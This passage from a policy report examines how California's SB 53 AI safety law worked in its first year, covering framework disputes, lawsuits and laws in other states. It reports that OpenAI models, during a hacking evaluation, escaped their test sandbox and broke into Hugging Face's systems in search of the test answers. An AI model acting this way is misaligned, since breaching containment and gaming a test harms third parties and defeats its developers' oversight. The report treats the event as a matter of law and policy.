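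OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the report it published with the model. Its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

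The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Neither group was neutral, since both had supported the law and OpenAI had subpoenaed both in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

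A court would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had written for its own use. If the safeguards were mandatory for every High model, OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. Acting in good faith would not excuse that failure, because the law's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements.

If the sentence has two meanings, the court would have to decide who benefits from the ambiguity. Judges often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but they also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading. Reading the framework against the company that wrote it would encourage companies to write clearly, while a narrow reading would reward the company with the vaguest framework.

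OpenAI called the explanation it published with the model a clarification. If it was instead a material change to the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

A representative of the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by December 2026. The Attorney General and a court have the power to settle the question, but they have not done so in public. Nobody had that power when Meta and Salesforce disputed what their White House commitments meant.

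### An incident outside the reporting duty

The best-known safety failure of SB 53's first year tested a different part of the law. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test.

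According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no such harm had occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

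The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. A prosecutor could therefore have argued that the fourth type applied, but would have needed evidence that the models deceived OpenAI and that this increased the danger of a catastrophe.

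The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed would probably have covered the breakout if the models were large enough, because its reporting duty did not depend on harm and extended to models acting on their own. SB 53's sponsors also started with a broader definition of an incident, but legislators limited some types to those that cause harm. OpenAI disclosed the breakout anyway, five days after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked.

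States then turned to much older laws. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in 14 other states, not including California, told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They demanded that it stop such evaluations until it showed that it could control them.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company.

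California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct harms or endangers the community, and that its safety and security promises are deceptive.

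OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) linked the case to the state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither newspaper account mentions a claim under SB 53. A practical reason to prefer the older laws is that SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not mention court orders, and Bonta wanted OpenAI to change how it works.

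The case gives some support to people who said in 2024 that companies were already answerable for what they told the public about safety. But it came only after a serious incident. Bonta complained that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" had left the full extent of the violations unknown, although California's transparency law had been in force for more than ten months by then.

### Whether binding promises became weaker

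SB 53 tests more directly than SB 1047 would have whether companies promise less once their promises are binding. Under SB 1047's reasonable-care standard, a vague plan could have counted against a company. SB 53 has no such standard, so a company takes very little legal risk by writing "we will apply appropriate safeguards" and more by writing "we will run this test on every High model".

The law does set a minimum. A framework that ignored thresholds would not comply, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The law is less clear about how much detail a company must give. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), treated the level of detail as one of the main choices California still had to make. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report and was a leader of the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, has since joined Anthropic.

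The evidence so far is mixed. Several companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from dropping one of the strongest pledges, its promise to pause training, less than two months after the law took effect. The timing doesn't show that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their promises, because Anthropic blamed competition rather than the law, and OpenAI had loosened its own framework before the law existed.

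SB 53 lets companies remove rules from their own safety frameworks. Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing any model that gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen, and its new model does exactly that. Releasing the model would violate SB 53. But if the company first deletes the rule and publishes a justification, it can release the model without breaking its framework. The law does not require the justification to be persuasive.

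Because the law allows 30 days to publish an explanation, a company might try to change a rule, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A court might reject this, since the law also requires companies to publish the framework they follow. Either way, a company can legally abandon a promise as long as it does so openly.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called SB 53 a low floor for this reason. He told Nolan that it basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". That is fair, and it would also describe the Seoul commitments. SB 53 made the company's promise binding but left the company free to revise it.

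A large developer now risks a fine if it makes a material change without explaining it, which improves on both the pledges and SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

Other states have built on SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same as SB 1047, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version that December, her office announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million, close to California's.

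Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Like the audit in SB 1047, this requirement is a new duty, not a codified promise. But it addresses the main weakness of a law based on companies' own frameworks, which is that outsiders can't easily tell whether companies follow them.

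In February 2026, Wiener said it was too early to judge SB 53 but predicted that audits could come back under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). President Trump signed the order in the headline in December 2025 as part of an effort to replace state AI laws with a single national policy.

### New promises in September 2026

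After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began asking for stronger regulation, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August 2026, the company said SB 53 should go further. An expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. On 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI was also calling for binding federal rules.

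The call for federal rules is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 letter to Wiener, but the request to California is harder to reconcile with it. Whatever its motive, OpenAI no longer objected in principle to a state imposing duties beyond those it had accepted voluntarily.

The federal government chose another set of unenforceable safety promises. On 29 September Trump and leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls". Most of these companies had also made the White House commitments three years earlier.

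Earlier that month, Wiener and the legislators behind the other two state laws, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had proposed a voluntary agreement. They asked the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The companies would negotiate the terms among themselves, and independent third parties would verify compliance. The legislators stressed that this "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" would not replace state, federal or international action.

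The proposed agreement could start before any legislature acted, and it would have companies slow down, which none of the three state laws requires, as their authors describe them. It also includes the outside checking that the 2023 and 2024 pledges lacked. These differences make the proposal seem less of a reversal for Wiener, who had said after the veto that voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they might support a slowdown if others joined and everyone could verify it, so the legislators were asking for something close to the companies' stated conditions.

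Newsom also returned to the idea of a shutdown capability, which the bill he vetoed would have required. CBS News reported that he signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

California's first official figures under SB 53 are due from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must summarise whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymised, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.
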